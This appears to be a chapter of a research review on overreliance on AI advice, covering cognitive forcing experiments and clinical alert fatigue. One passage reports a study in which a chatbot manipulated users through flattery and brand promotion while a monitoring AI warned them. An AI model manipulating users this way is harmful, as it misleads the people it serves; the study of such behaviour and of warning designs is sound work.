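| What happens to the other 30 cases | Right with explanations (of 90) | Right with prediction-only (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| The user works another half hour at the same accuracy | 76.5 | 72 |
| The AI decides them alone and is right 75% of the time | 73.5 | 72 |
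| Nobody decides them, which is as bad as a wrong decision | 51 | 72 |

Explanations lead to more correct decisions overall if more than 21 of the 30 remaining cases (70%) turn out right. A hospital that can send the extra cases to another doctor might therefore prefer explanations, while an emergency team whose patients get worse while waiting might not.

Sometimes a missed case does no harm, as when an auditor checks as many invoices as time allows. In that situation, prediction-only advice yields 21 more correct decisions and 9 more wrong ones, so it is the worse choice if the harm from a wrong decision is more than about 2.3 times the benefit of a correct one.

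The calculation also assumes that explanations help just as much under time pressure. If the user skimmed them and was right only 80% of the time, she would spend 20 extra seconds on each case without being any more accurate.

Swaroop and colleagues' participants faced a similar tradeoff. At the average speeds and scores in the second experiment, a participant with timers who saw the advice first would complete about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and earn about 22 points, compared with about 22 puzzles and 17 points for one who answered before seeing it. But the participant who saw the advice first would also accept about seven wrong or inferior recommendations, compared with about four. Seeing the advice first could therefore be worse for treating patients if a wrong medicine is dangerous, even though it earned more points.

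### Saving time for doubtful advice

Users can spend more time on some cases than on others. Rastogi and colleagues showed mathematically that, under some assumptions, people should spend as long as possible on predictions with low AI confidence and as little as possible on the rest. One assumption is that extra time makes people more accurate on the low-confidence predictions.

They tested this in a second experiment with 479 people, using the same student task. The AI had only seven of the ten details, so people could know things that it didn't. Some participants got 25 seconds for a case when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. Others had the same time limits and also saw whether the confidence was low or high. The comparison groups that also used the AI got either 17.5 seconds for every case or a random mix of 10 and 25 seconds.

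Extra time alone made little difference. When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, people who got extra time without a label were right 37.5% of the time, about the same as the 36% in the comparison groups. People who got both extra time and the label were right 43.8% of the time, a significant improvement. The experiment can't show whether the label needed the extra time to work, because nobody saw labels with a fixed time limit.

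The schedule without labels may have made people distrust the AI. They agreed with its high-confidence predictions 84% of the time, compared with 88% in the other groups without labels. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that getting more time only for the AI's low-confidence predictions made the AI seem worse than it was.

Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group, including people who worked without AI. On cases where the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people without AI were right 61.8% of the time, compared with 43.8% for people who had both the label and the extra time. Even with 25 seconds and a warning, people followed many wrong predictions they would probably have avoided without the AI.

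## What does it cost to make people think before they accept advice?

People who have extra time and a warning can still accept the AI's answer without thinking about it. Cognitive forcing makes this harder by requiring them to do something first, such as give their own answer. In the best-known experiment, it reduced overreliance but did not improve people's decisions overall. Later experiments have had mixed results, and it is unclear how long any benefit lasts.

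### From medical checklists to AI interfaces

Cognitive forcing comes largely from medicine, where doctors can make a wrong diagnosis even when they know enough to make the right one. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O’Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) describes cognitive bias as an important source of diagnostic error and a difficult subject to teach. Training courses teach doctors about common biases in the hope that doctors will recognize them later. Cognitive forcing instead intervenes while a doctor is deciding. For example, a checklist can remind her of diagnoses she hasn't considered, and a diagnostic time-out makes her pause before she commits to one. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports that studies suggest forcing improves diagnoses more than training does.

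Buçinca and colleagues thought AI users needed similar help, because people often don't read the AI's reasons closely. A better explanation won't help someone who doesn't think about it, but changing the order of events on the screen might.

### Three forcing designs

To test this, the researchers showed 199 people photographs of meals. For each meal, participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that had a similar flavor. They made each choice from a list of about ten options. An answer was fully correct only if they picked both the right ingredient and the best replacement.

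A simulated AI was right about which ingredient to replace in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing one that contained little. People could catch this mistake because the AI listed the ingredients it had recognized. If rice was in the photograph but not on the list, for example, they had good reason to doubt the suggestion.

Two simple displays showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. The explanation estimated how much carbohydrate each of four replacements would save and how similar it would taste. One of these displays also gave the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Three forcing designs provided the same suggestion and explanation in a different way:

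- **Advice on request.** People saw the advice only if they clicked a button. The researchers expected people to take more interest in advice they had asked for.
- **Own answer first.** People answered alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer. The researchers hoped that they would be curious about why the AI disagreed.
- **A 30-second wait.** A message said that the AI was processing the image. The researchers hoped that people would form their own answer while they waited and then compare the explanation with it.

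Another group had no AI. Most participants used two different designs, each for 12 meals plus one for practice. The table groups the two simple displays together and the three forcing designs together. For people without AI, "AI wrong" refers to the meals that the AI got wrong for everyone else.

| | No AI | Simple displays | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
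| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Fully correct, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Fully correct, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing people to think first reduced overreliance on its choice of ingredient from 64% to 48% and raised the share of people who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. But people without AI found it 49% of the time, so forcing undid less than half of the harm from the wrong advice. Forcing also did not significantly reduce how often people copied the AI's entire wrong answer, including the replacement (26%, compared with 30% for the simple displays).

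Forcing did not improve performance across all meals. One likely reason is that it made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right. If x is the share of people using the simple displays who found the right ingredient when the AI was right, then

0.75x + 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.56

so x is 72%. The same calculation gives 67% for the forcing designs. Forcing therefore seems to have cost about 5 points when the AI was right and gained 19 when it was wrong. Since the AI was right three times as often, these effects nearly cancelled out. The 5-point loss is only a rough estimate from rounded averages, and it could be due to chance.

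The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show which is best. Everyone who used the AI could also see explanations, so the experiment doesn't show whether forcing would work as well if people saw only a prediction.

### Did people dislike having to think?

People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple displays (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They rated the task's difficulty, the study's measure of mental demand, about the same for both (2.84 and 2.86). Trust was slightly lower with forcing (3.72 and 3.91), as was the wish to use the system frequently (3.62 and 3.78), but neither difference was statistically significant.

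The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. That claim is based on correlations. When the AI was wrong, people who trusted it less and were less keen to use it tended to do better. Those who thought the task was harder were also more likely to find the right ingredient.

These correlations don't show that forcing made people dislike the system. People who notice the AI's mistakes have reason to trust it less, whichever design they use, and people who copy its answers will probably find the task easy. So the evidence that people disliked forcing is weaker than the abstract suggests, although they did find forcing more complex.

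Buçinca and colleagues did not include decision time among their outcomes, and a design can take a lot of time without feeling difficult. In Swaroop and colleagues' timed puzzles, having to answer before seeing the AI's advice slowed people down.

The effort people will tolerate probably depends on the setting. An expert interviewed for Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* argued that doctors and judges may accept some friction because their decisions matter so much, whereas people using a consumer product or making routine decisions usually abandon a system that demands mental effort. The meal experiment can't show how many people would have switched to an easier system, because they didn't have that option.

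### Who benefits from forcing?

*Need for cognition* is a person's willingness to make a mental effort when she doesn't have to. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that people with more of this personality trait tend to seek out more information and process it more deeply. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questions and divided participants into a high half and a low half. The table shows their results for meals that the AI got wrong.

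| | High, simple displays | High, forcing | Low, simple displays | Low, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Chose another wrong ingredient | 16% | 15% | 38% | 39% |
| Fully correct | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

The researchers concluded that forcing people to think mainly helped those with a high need for cognition, and so could widen the gap between them and people with a low need. Fully correct answers rose significantly in the high group, by 9 points, and by only 3 points in the low group. But the 6-point difference between these gains has a standard error of about 4 points, based on the paper's test statistics, so it could easily be due to chance. Both groups also got significantly better at finding the right ingredient, by 21 points in the high group and 17 in the low group.

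With the simple displays, the high group accepted the AI's wrong ingredient much more often than the low group. But the low group more often chose a wrong ingredient that the AI hadn't suggested, which doesn't count as overreliance. Across all meals, the high group still gave nearly twice as many fully correct answers (44%, compared with 23%).

Perhaps surprisingly, people who enjoy thinking minded forcing more than those who enjoy it less. Among people with a high need for cognition, average trust was 3.56 with forcing and 3.89 with the simple displays, and willingness to use the system was also significantly lower with forcing. Among those with a low need for cognition, neither rating differed significantly. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that this second group might accept, and benefit from, stricter designs.

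*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which Vejandla and colleagues tested three forcing designs with 373 people who assessed the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. The designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

One possible reason is that thinking harder doesn't help much when there is nothing to check the advice against. In the meal task, people could look for the missing ingredient in the photograph. At the time of the decision, there is no similar way to check a prediction that a patient will become violent. A person who already shares the AI's bias may also think harder and find more reasons to agree with it.

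### Forcing people to think while they write

Forcing may work differently when the AI writes text, because people can edit its answer or combine it with their own. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, studied this with 34 employees of a large company that wanted good answers for training a language model. Each employee answered eight questions about personnel policies, such as maternity leave and travel, with a reference document and an AI's draft answer to consult. Half of the drafts contained claims that the document didn't support.

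The researchers assigned each employee one of three designs, which appeared on half the tasks. One made people write their own answer before they saw the AI's draft. Another made them read the document first. The third highlighted the sentences in the document that most resembled the draft, but people could ignore the highlights, so this design arguably didn't force anyone to think.

None of the designs significantly reduced the use of wrong drafts or their harm to the final answers. According to the paper's introduction, forcing improved overall answer quality, but that result was not statistically significant (p = .079).

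However, forcing had little overreliance to prevent. Employees used the AI's text in 92% of tasks when the draft was right and 13% when it was wrong, a d′ of about 2.5. They had instructions to check the draft against the document, which was on the same screen. With only about 11 people assigned to each design, the study could also have missed a useful effect.

It did reveal a kind of error that multiple-choice experiments can't detect. In answering a question about booking hotels for personal travel, one employee copied the AI's wrong claim that staff could use the company credit card, then added the correct instruction to use a personal card. The answer contradicted itself. People who have worked out the right answer may still combine it with the AI's answer instead of choosing between them.

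Answering first doesn't always protect people either. One employee who had to answer before seeing the AI's draft wrote that they didn't have the information. After seeing the draft, they changed their answer to say that the customer had to sign up for benefits with a new employer, a claim the document didn't support.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had more success with questions about the AI's plan for a piece of writing. Many AI systems now list their planned steps so that users can check whether the plan fits their request. In this experiment, 214 people reviewed such plans and the resulting drafts, such as an analysis of product reviews. Some had to answer short questions about the plan before they could review the draft.

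The researchers asked one group to identify the plan's unstated assumptions. They asked a second group how the result would change if the AI altered an important step. A third group answered both sets of questions, and a fourth answered neither.

The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental load, but people thought the questions about altered steps were more helpful. A company that chose the design users said they preferred could therefore pick the less effective one. Asking both sets of questions seemed to bring no extra benefit and may even have been harmful.

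### A warning may be enough

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested whether making people think adds anything to a warning. They asked 150 people to plan a trip and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes used manipulative tactics, such as flattery or promoting a particular brand. A second AI program monitored the conversation and, when it detected manipulation, warned some people through a cartoon dog.

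People who saw no warning followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Those who saw a warning that asked them to reflect followed significantly fewer, 53.7%. Those who also had to write a response to the warning followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either other group.

With only 30 people in each group, this result doesn't show that writing a response made the warning less effective, but it gives no sign that the extra work helped. Two other groups, one with forcing and one without, learned about manipulation before the conversation. Neither followed significantly fewer recommendations than people who had no help.

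Four in five participants never flagged a manipulative message, and even those who resisted the manipulation rarely reported it. The researchers conclude that people may resist manipulation without explicitly recognizing it. If so, a short warning could work without making people analyze what the chatbot is doing.

### Giving people only part of the answer

Another way to make people think is to leave part of the reasoning for them to complete. In 2025, de Jong, Paananen and colleagues tested this by showing people partial solutions. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, but seeing the complete solution reduced that reliance further.

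This fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments, where showing people only half a route would have made them do more of the work but might have left out the part that crossed a wall. Leaving out information can make people think more, but it can also remove what they need to find the mistake.

Turning a statement into a question may avoid this problem. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Danry and colleagues in which an AI presented its assessments of arguments as questions. People were better at judging the arguments than with ordinary explanations or no feedback. The AI could still direct their attention to a weakness, but they had to decide for themselves whether it mattered.

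### How often must the AI be wrong?

Forcing can help only when the AI is wrong, but it takes effort in every case where it appears. In the meal experiment, it gained about 19 points on finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong and lost about 5 when it was right. If these effects stayed the same at other error rates, forcing would increase the number of right answers only if the AI's error rate, e, satisfied

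19e > 5(1 − e)

This means an error rate above about 21%. For fully correct answers, the same method gives a threshold of about 44%. Both figures are rough, but they show why forcing made so little difference overall when the AI was wrong a quarter of the time.

A more accurate AI makes forcing harder to justify. Suppose an AI advises on 1,000 cases and is wrong in 50 of them. If forcing had the same effects as it did on finding the right ingredient, it would add 9.5 right answers in those 50 cases and remove 47.5 in the other 950. It would be worthwhile only if correcting one of the AI's mistakes mattered at least five times as much as losing a right answer. That could be true if the mistake is a dangerous prescription and the lost right answer only leads to an unnecessary test.

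A 30-second wait in each of the 1,000 cases adds up to more than eight hours, or about 53 minutes for each additional mistake that people correct. If the AI is wrong in 250 of the cases, that falls to about 11 minutes per additional mistake corrected. These figures hold if the wait works as well as the average forcing design and people do nothing else useful while they wait.

Buçinca et al. and Ashktorab et al. therefore suggest using forcing selectively, for instance when the AI is unsure. The table shows a hypothetical AI that is wrong in 5 of 50 high-confidence cases and 20 of 50 low-confidence ones, with the same estimated effects applied to both kinds of case.

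| Where people must wait 30 seconds | Right answers gained | Right answers lost | Net gain | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 cases | 4.8 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 50 minutes |
| Low-confidence cases only | 3.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 25 minutes |
| High-confidence cases only | 1.0 | 2.3 | −1.3 | 25 minutes |

Forcing people to think only when the AI has low confidence takes half as long and more than doubles the net gain. But if the AI is confidently wrong about a dangerous case, the user won't be prompted to think when she most needs to.

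Users may also start to treat the absence of a prompt as a sign that they can safely accept the advice. Ashktorab and colleagues found possible signs of this problem. On tasks without forcing, employees used the AI's text 61% of the time if they had to answer first on their other tasks, and 42% of the time if they saw highlights on those tasks instead. The researchers suspect people were making up for the extra effort, but the groups were small and the difference was not significant (p = .09).

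### Does the effect last?

Most of the evidence comes from people who had just started using the design. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes, and participants used each design for only 13 meals. That is long enough to show how people respond to a new design, but not how a doctor would respond to the same prompt after several months.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a computer security experiment in which designs that briefly blocked a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. But they also cite evidence from the same field that people respond less to warnings they have seen many times. Changing a warning's appearance can slow this decline. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to language models, notes that some studies have found that forcing designs made people rely on automation too much, and it connects forcing with alert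 fatigue among doctors.

Each forcing design gives experienced users a way to avoid thinking. They can click for the advice immediately, enter any answer just to see the AI's, or check their email during a 30-second wait. The design would then take up their time without preventing mistakes.

On the other hand, people who keep making the effort may learn from it. According to Ghosh and colleagues, some explanations that make people reason for themselves have helped them learn over the longer term without reducing immediate accuracy. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Gajos and Mamykina in which people retained knowledge only when they actively considered the AI's recommendations. People who learn this way could get better at spotting mistakes even as they grow used to the prompts.

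A study lasting several months could test which effect is stronger by recording people's own answers before they see the advice. If those answers became faster and less accurate, people would probably be entering them just to get past the prompt, whereas rising accuracy would mean they were learning from the effort.

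## What happens when clinicians receive too many warnings?

Many doctors prescribe through software that checks each order and interrupts them when it finds a possible danger. Studies of these alerts show how people respond to warnings they see every day for years. Doctors dismiss most of the alerts, often with good reason, but the habit may lead them to dismiss one that would have prevented harm. Most of the alerts studied come from fixed rules, not AI, but AI warnings can cause the same problem.

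### How an alert interrupts a prescription

A prescribing alert starts with a database of rules, such as a list of drugs that interact. When a doctor enters an order, the software compares it with the patient's other drugs and recorded allergies. If a rule matches, a message halts the order until the doctor cancels it or overrides the alert. Some systems also prompt the doctor for a reason.

Screen design can make an alert hard to follow. *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, 2009) describes an alert at a Rotterdam hospital that appeared when a doctor ordered iron for a patient on the antibiotic ciprofloxacin. Iron reduces absorption of the antibiotic, so the patient should take the antibiotic at least two hours before the iron. But the message began with the reason and a suggestion to stop the iron, and doctors had to scroll down to find the instruction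 about timing. They could stop the old drug, cancel the new one or override the alert, but they couldn't change the times from that screen. A doctor who wanted to follow the advice could override the alert and edit the order afterward, so an override could mean that the alert had worked.

Among alerts of this type, 17% appeared even though the doctor had already set the times correctly.

### Is an override a mistake?

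*Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. These are the most widely cited figures on overrides. In one study, clinicians overrode only 27% of alerts about serious overdoses.

Doctors may have good reasons to override an alert, so a high override rate doesn't show that they are careless. The patient may have taken the same drugs together for years, the allergy record may be wrong, or the doctor may plan to watch for side effects. To find out how often overrides are justified, reviewers check a sample against patients' charts and medical guidelines. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies of overrides, most of which included such a check. The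 share of overrides that reviewers considered appropriate ranged from 29% to 100% and depended heavily on the type of alert. It was about 83% to 100% for allergy alerts, but 12% to 88% for alerts about drugs and kidney function.

When reviewers examined overrides of drug-interaction alerts, they approved none in one intensive-care study and 84% in another. The gap probably reflects how the researchers sampled and judged the overrides, as well as the quality of the doctors' decisions. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), reviewers examined 496 overrides of interaction alerts by the 62 primary-care clinicians with the highest override rates, and approved 68%. Even these clinicians were usually right, but many of their other overrides exposed patients to serious risks, such as sharp falls in blood pressure.

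Some doctors do seem to tell good alerts from bad ones. According to van der Sijs, a 2002 study by Oppenheim and colleagues looked at alerts about doses for patients with kidney problems. About 39% of the alerts were false. Doctors overrode 68% of all the alerts and 48% of the valid ones, so the share of false alerts they overrode must have been about

(0.68 − 0.61 × 0.48) / 0.39 ≈ 99%

The clinicians rejected nearly all the false alerts and accepted about half of the valid ones. They distinguished between the two well, although rejecting the other 48% of valid alerts could have included some dangerous mistakes.

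Inappropriate overrides are associated with more harm. Poly and colleagues describe an intensive-care study by Wong and colleagues that found 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. Most inappropriate overrides therefore led to no recorded injury, and a few appropriate ones did lead to one, because a risky drug is sometimes still the best choice.

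Accepting an alert can also be a mistake. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) studied alerts that recommended blood-pressure treatment for patients with kidney disease. When doctors accepted an order the alert had preselected, they signed it only about a third of the time. Some signed orders were errors. One patient found losartan, a blood-pressure drug, on their medication list and wrote that they had never taken it. The doctor replied that ordering it had probably been a misunderstanding.

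### Why most alerts about rare dangers are false

Even accurate software produces mostly false alerts when the danger is rare. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) cites estimates of 4.2 allergic drug reactions per 1,000 hospital stays in Singapore and 1.8 in Korea. Suppose software checks 10,000 patients, each during one hospital stay, and flags 95% of those who would have a reaction and 5% of those who wouldn't. At Singapore's rate, it would produce about 40 correct alerts and 500 false ones.

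At the Singapore rate, 42 of the patients would have a reaction, and the software flags 40 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 9,958, which adds 498 false alerts. Only 40 of the 538 alerts, or 7%, are true. In general, the share of true alerts is

ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]

where p is the share of patients in danger, s is the share of dangerous cases the software flags, and f is the share of safe cases it flags.

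| Patients in danger (per 1,000) | Dangerous cases flagged | Safe cases flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 95% | 5% | 40 | 498 | 7% |
| 1.8 | 95% | 5% | 17 | 499 | 3% |
| 4.2 | 99% | 1% | 42 | 100 | 29% |
| 200 | 95% | 5% | 1,900 | 400 | 83% |

The same software's alerts are right 83% of the time when one patient in five is in danger, but only 7% of the time when danger is as rare as in Singapore. Cutting both of its error rates to 1% helps a lot, but most alerts in the rarer case are still false. Real systems check every order, and a patient may have dozens, so the chance of danger at each check is usually even lower.

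This also makes override rates hard to interpret. A doctor who judged all 538 alerts perfectly would override 93% of them. One who overrode every alert without reading it would have a similar rate, 100%, but would miss all 40 true alerts. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) notes that research has nevertheless relied largely on overrides and response times to infer alert fatigue.

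### Overload or desensitization?

Alert fatigue has two main explanations. One is overload, in which clinicians receive so many uninformative alerts that they lack the time or attention to pick out the useful ones. The other is desensitization, in which people respond less to an alert the more often they see it. Hospitals should remove uninformative alerts if the problem is overload, but changing how an old alert looks might be enough if it is desensitization.

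*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations with three and a half years of records on 112 primary care clinicians in a network of clinics in and around New York City. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 alerts about allergies and drug interactions. They typically accepted about a fifth of the reminders but less than 1% of the drug alerts.

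Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each 5-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient within a year. The number of patients or visits they had in a year made no difference. These results support the explanation that uninformative alerts overload clinicians, with repeated reminders used as a proxy for uninformative alerts.

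A 30% drop in the acceptance rate with each added reminder is large enough that adding one could reduce the total number clinicians accept. Suppose a clinician gets three reminders per visit, close to the study's median of 3.2, and accepts 20% of them, or 0.60 per visit. With four reminders, she would accept 14%, or 0.56, and with five, 9.8%, or 0.49. But the estimate is uncertain. If the true drop were 18%, the smallest in the range that fits the data, the total would keep rising up to about five reminders per visit.

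The study is also observational, so the extra reminders may not have caused the lower acceptance. Reminders that clinicians ignore often appear again at the patient's next visit, so ignoring them could increase both their number and the share of repeats. Clinicians who got more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which counts against a simple limit on attention. The number of patients and visits was unrelated to acceptance, but Ancker and colleagues had no data on time pressure or interruptions, so they can't show that hurried clinicians handle alerts as well as unhurried ones.

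The evidence against desensitization is weaker. Only six new reminders had enough data to track responses over time. Responses to one peaked early and then fell, but it was a flu vaccine reminder, and patients who came in late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. The other five showed no sustained decline from the start. However, these clinicians already received thousands of reminders a year, so they may have become desensitized to reminders in general before the new ones appeared. Ancker and colleagues also cite a randomized trial of alerts about recruiting patients for research, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

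Clinicians may also dismiss repeated warnings because they remember their earlier decision. In Ancker and colleagues' data, if a clinician overrode a reminder the first time, the chance of overriding it later was 88%, compared with 52% if the clinician had accepted it. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* found that the odds of accepting an interaction alert were 97% lower if the patient had already received the drug. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025), a study of alerts based on patients' genes, doctors were more likely to accept an alert when more time had passed since the last prescription, especially after about 409 days. A doctor who has seen a patient tolerate a drug learns little from another warning about it, but the warning may be worth reconsidering after a year or more.

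### Can hospitals cut alerts without missing harm?

A fall in the override rate is a poor sign of success because it can happen without anyone paying more attention to alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital removed irrelevant alerts. The removal alone could explain the whole drop. If pharmacists accept 70 of 1,000 alerts and the hospital removes 500 that nobody would have accepted, they now accept 70 of 500, and the override rate falls from 93% to 86%.

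Fewer alerts are safer only if doctors pay enough extra attention to those that remain. In the Singapore example, suppose the hospital makes the software stricter, so that it flags 80% of dangerous cases and 1% of safe ones. The number of alerts falls from 538 to 133, but the software misses about eight reactions instead of two. If doctors acted on half of the true alerts before the change, they would have prevented about 20 reactions. To prevent more than that after the change, they would have to act on more than 59% of the true alerts.

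The best test of showing fewer warnings comes from intensive care. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that doctors there override about 90% of interaction alerts, and that 84% of these overrides seem appropriate. It describes a trial with 9,887 patients in which nine Dutch units switched, in random order, to software that warned only about interactions that posed a high risk in intensive care. After the switch, patients received 12% fewer high-risk combinations relative to the number of drugs given, adjusted for differences between patients and units. They also spent less time in intensive care, and staff more often monitored the high-risk combinations properly.

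This is much better evidence than a lower override rate, because it shows a change in what patients received. But four of the nine units had not used interaction alerts before. For them, the trial introduced alerts rather than reducing them, so part of the benefit could have come from having any alerts at all.

Hospitals can also rank alerts by severity, which resembles labeling AI advice with a level of confidence. The American Medical Informatics Association's *Best Practices for Reducing Unnecessary Medication Alerts* (January 2025) advised limiting interaction alerts to severe risks. Just labeling the severity may backfire. In Rotterdam, van der Sijs found that adding severity to the alert text left doctors better informed but made them override alerts more often. Clinicians and pharmacists there also judged whether the hospital could turn off 24 frequently overridden alerts for everyone,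 and van der Sijs concluded that there were few opportunities to do so safely.

Some alerts are easier to remove because they have little to do with safety. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025) describes a hospital that warned doctors when a prescription contained so many drugs that it would reduce the hospital's reimbursement. After a survey of its doctors, the hospital removed this alert and another that only provided information.

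Alerts about drugs a patient has already received are another obvious target for cuts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) analyzed 101,492 allergy alerts from one year at a hospital in Alabama. Clinicians overrode 98.9% of them. Only 9.7% of the alerts involved the exact drug in the patient's allergy record, while the rest involved related drugs. In 70% of cases, the patient had received the prescribed drug before, and in 52% they had received it after staff recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues suggest that software could safely suppress between 52% and 70% of the alerts on this basis, but they didn't test this.

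Their figures also show a problem with suppressing all alerts for drugs that patients have received before. Clinicians accepted 1,074 alerts, and 718 of these were of that kind, so suppressing them would remove two-thirds of the alerts that clinicians acted on. Some of those may have been unnecessary, but others may have involved patients who reacted badly the first time, since a record that a patient received a drug doesn't prove that they tolerated it.

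Clinicians' past choices are also an unreliable guide to which alerts are useful. At the Alabama hospital, they overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others. Doctors there told the researchers informally that they often expected a false alert and picked a meaningless reason to dismiss it.

This is a problem for machine-learning filters that learn from past responses. At the Alabama hospital, a filter that always predicted an override would be right 98.9% of the time but would suppress every alert. A more useful filter needs a separate measure of which alerts matter and a limit on how many of those it may hide.

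Researchers set such a limit in a 2022 test on about 3.5 million medication alerts. They tuned the filter to keep 99% of relevant alerts, and it cut the total by 54%. Of the alerts that remained, 19% were relevant. These figures imply that for every 100,000 alerts, the filter would remove about 54,000, including roughly 90 relevant ones. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on what those 90 alerts were about and how many of them doctors would have heeded.

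AHRQ PSNet's *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (2024), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, describes a review by Graafsma and colleagues of AI filters for medication alerts. The reviewed studies reported fewer inappropriate alerts, but none tested its model on data from outside the setting where researchers developed it. *Beyond Human Error* (2026) adds that most of the evidence comes from simulations, and recommends trials to check whether filtered alerts are as safe as unfiltered ones.

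Sending the information to someone else may work better than interrupting the doctor. In van der Sijs's study of drugs that patients should take at different times, a Rotterdam team trained nurses and doctors, gave them daily feedback, and provided a table of the required intervals. The share of these combinations that nurses gave too close together fell from 56% to 36%, and was 39% two years later. Doctors still prescribed most of them incorrectly, but nurses corrected the times, often using the table on the wall where they prepared the drugs. A second attempt on more wards, in which staff did not receive the table or the same training, made no measurable difference.

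### Alerts from AI systems

AI can also generate alerts, for example by predicting that a patient is about to deteriorate. A doctor can look up the rule behind a rule-based alert, but a prediction may have no single reason behind it and may take longer to check. Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, found that digital systems reduced nurses' work in some settings, but added to it through alerts that required no action and information that nurses had to verify.

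Developers are trying to design AI systems that send fewer alerts. *A Clinical Decision Support System for Post-Surgical Cardiovascular Remote Monitoring* (2026) proposes an AI system for patients recovering from heart surgery. The system interrupts staff only for predictions of serious problems and leaves minor ones on a screen they can check. It suppresses predictions that fail an automatic check against their sources, limits alerts per hospital unit, and lets staff silence repeated alerts. The paper does not test the design's effect on staff or patients.

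Each of these measures could hide a danger. The AI's predictions may be least certain for the patients who most need attention, and if it suppresses those predictions, staff will see nothing unusual. A limit on alerts could cause the most harm on a night when several patients deteriorate at once. To detect such failures, a hospital would have to record the suppressed alerts and check what happened to those patients. The paper's planned audit log might make this possible.

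### Why do people dismiss warnings but accept explanations?

People who don't check the information they are given will do whatever takes the least effort. This is one reason extra information makes people reject alerts but accept an AI's advice. When an alert interrupts a doctor who has already chosen a drug, the easiest response is to dismiss it and carry on. An AI's explanation usually comes with an answer the person still needs, so accepting that answer is the easiest way to finish.

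The order also matters, because the doctor has already made her own decision by the time an alert appears. That decision can act as an anchor, as people's own answers seemed to in Cao and colleagues' experiment. Most experiments on explanations that show the AI's answer straight away don't give people such an anchor.

Ancker and colleagues suggest that clinicians may be matching their responses to how often an alert is worthwhile, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. If 7% of alerts are true, a doctor soon learns to expect false ones. In many of the experiments on explanations, by contrast, the AI's advice is right 75% of the time, so users learn to expect a correct answer, and a fluent explanation gives them little reason to doubt it.

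Neither accepting all advice nor dismissing all alerts helps people tell good information from bad. In signal detection theory, explanations often shift the response criterion, c, toward accepting everything, and frequent false alerts shift it toward rejecting everything, while sensitivity, d′, may hardly change. Adding reasons to alerts will therefore help only if the reasons make the alerts easier to check. A doctor can act on a message that a patient's last blood test showed a dangerous potassium level, but if the message states only that two drugs interact, she may already know that.

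Requests for permission from AI agents combine features of both. An agent that writes software, for instance, may ask its user to approve each command before it runs. Like an alert, the request interrupts the user and is usually about something harmless. But approving it is easiest, so a user who tires of these requests is likely to approve a dangerous command rather than block a safe one.

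## When does showing less information damage trust calibration?

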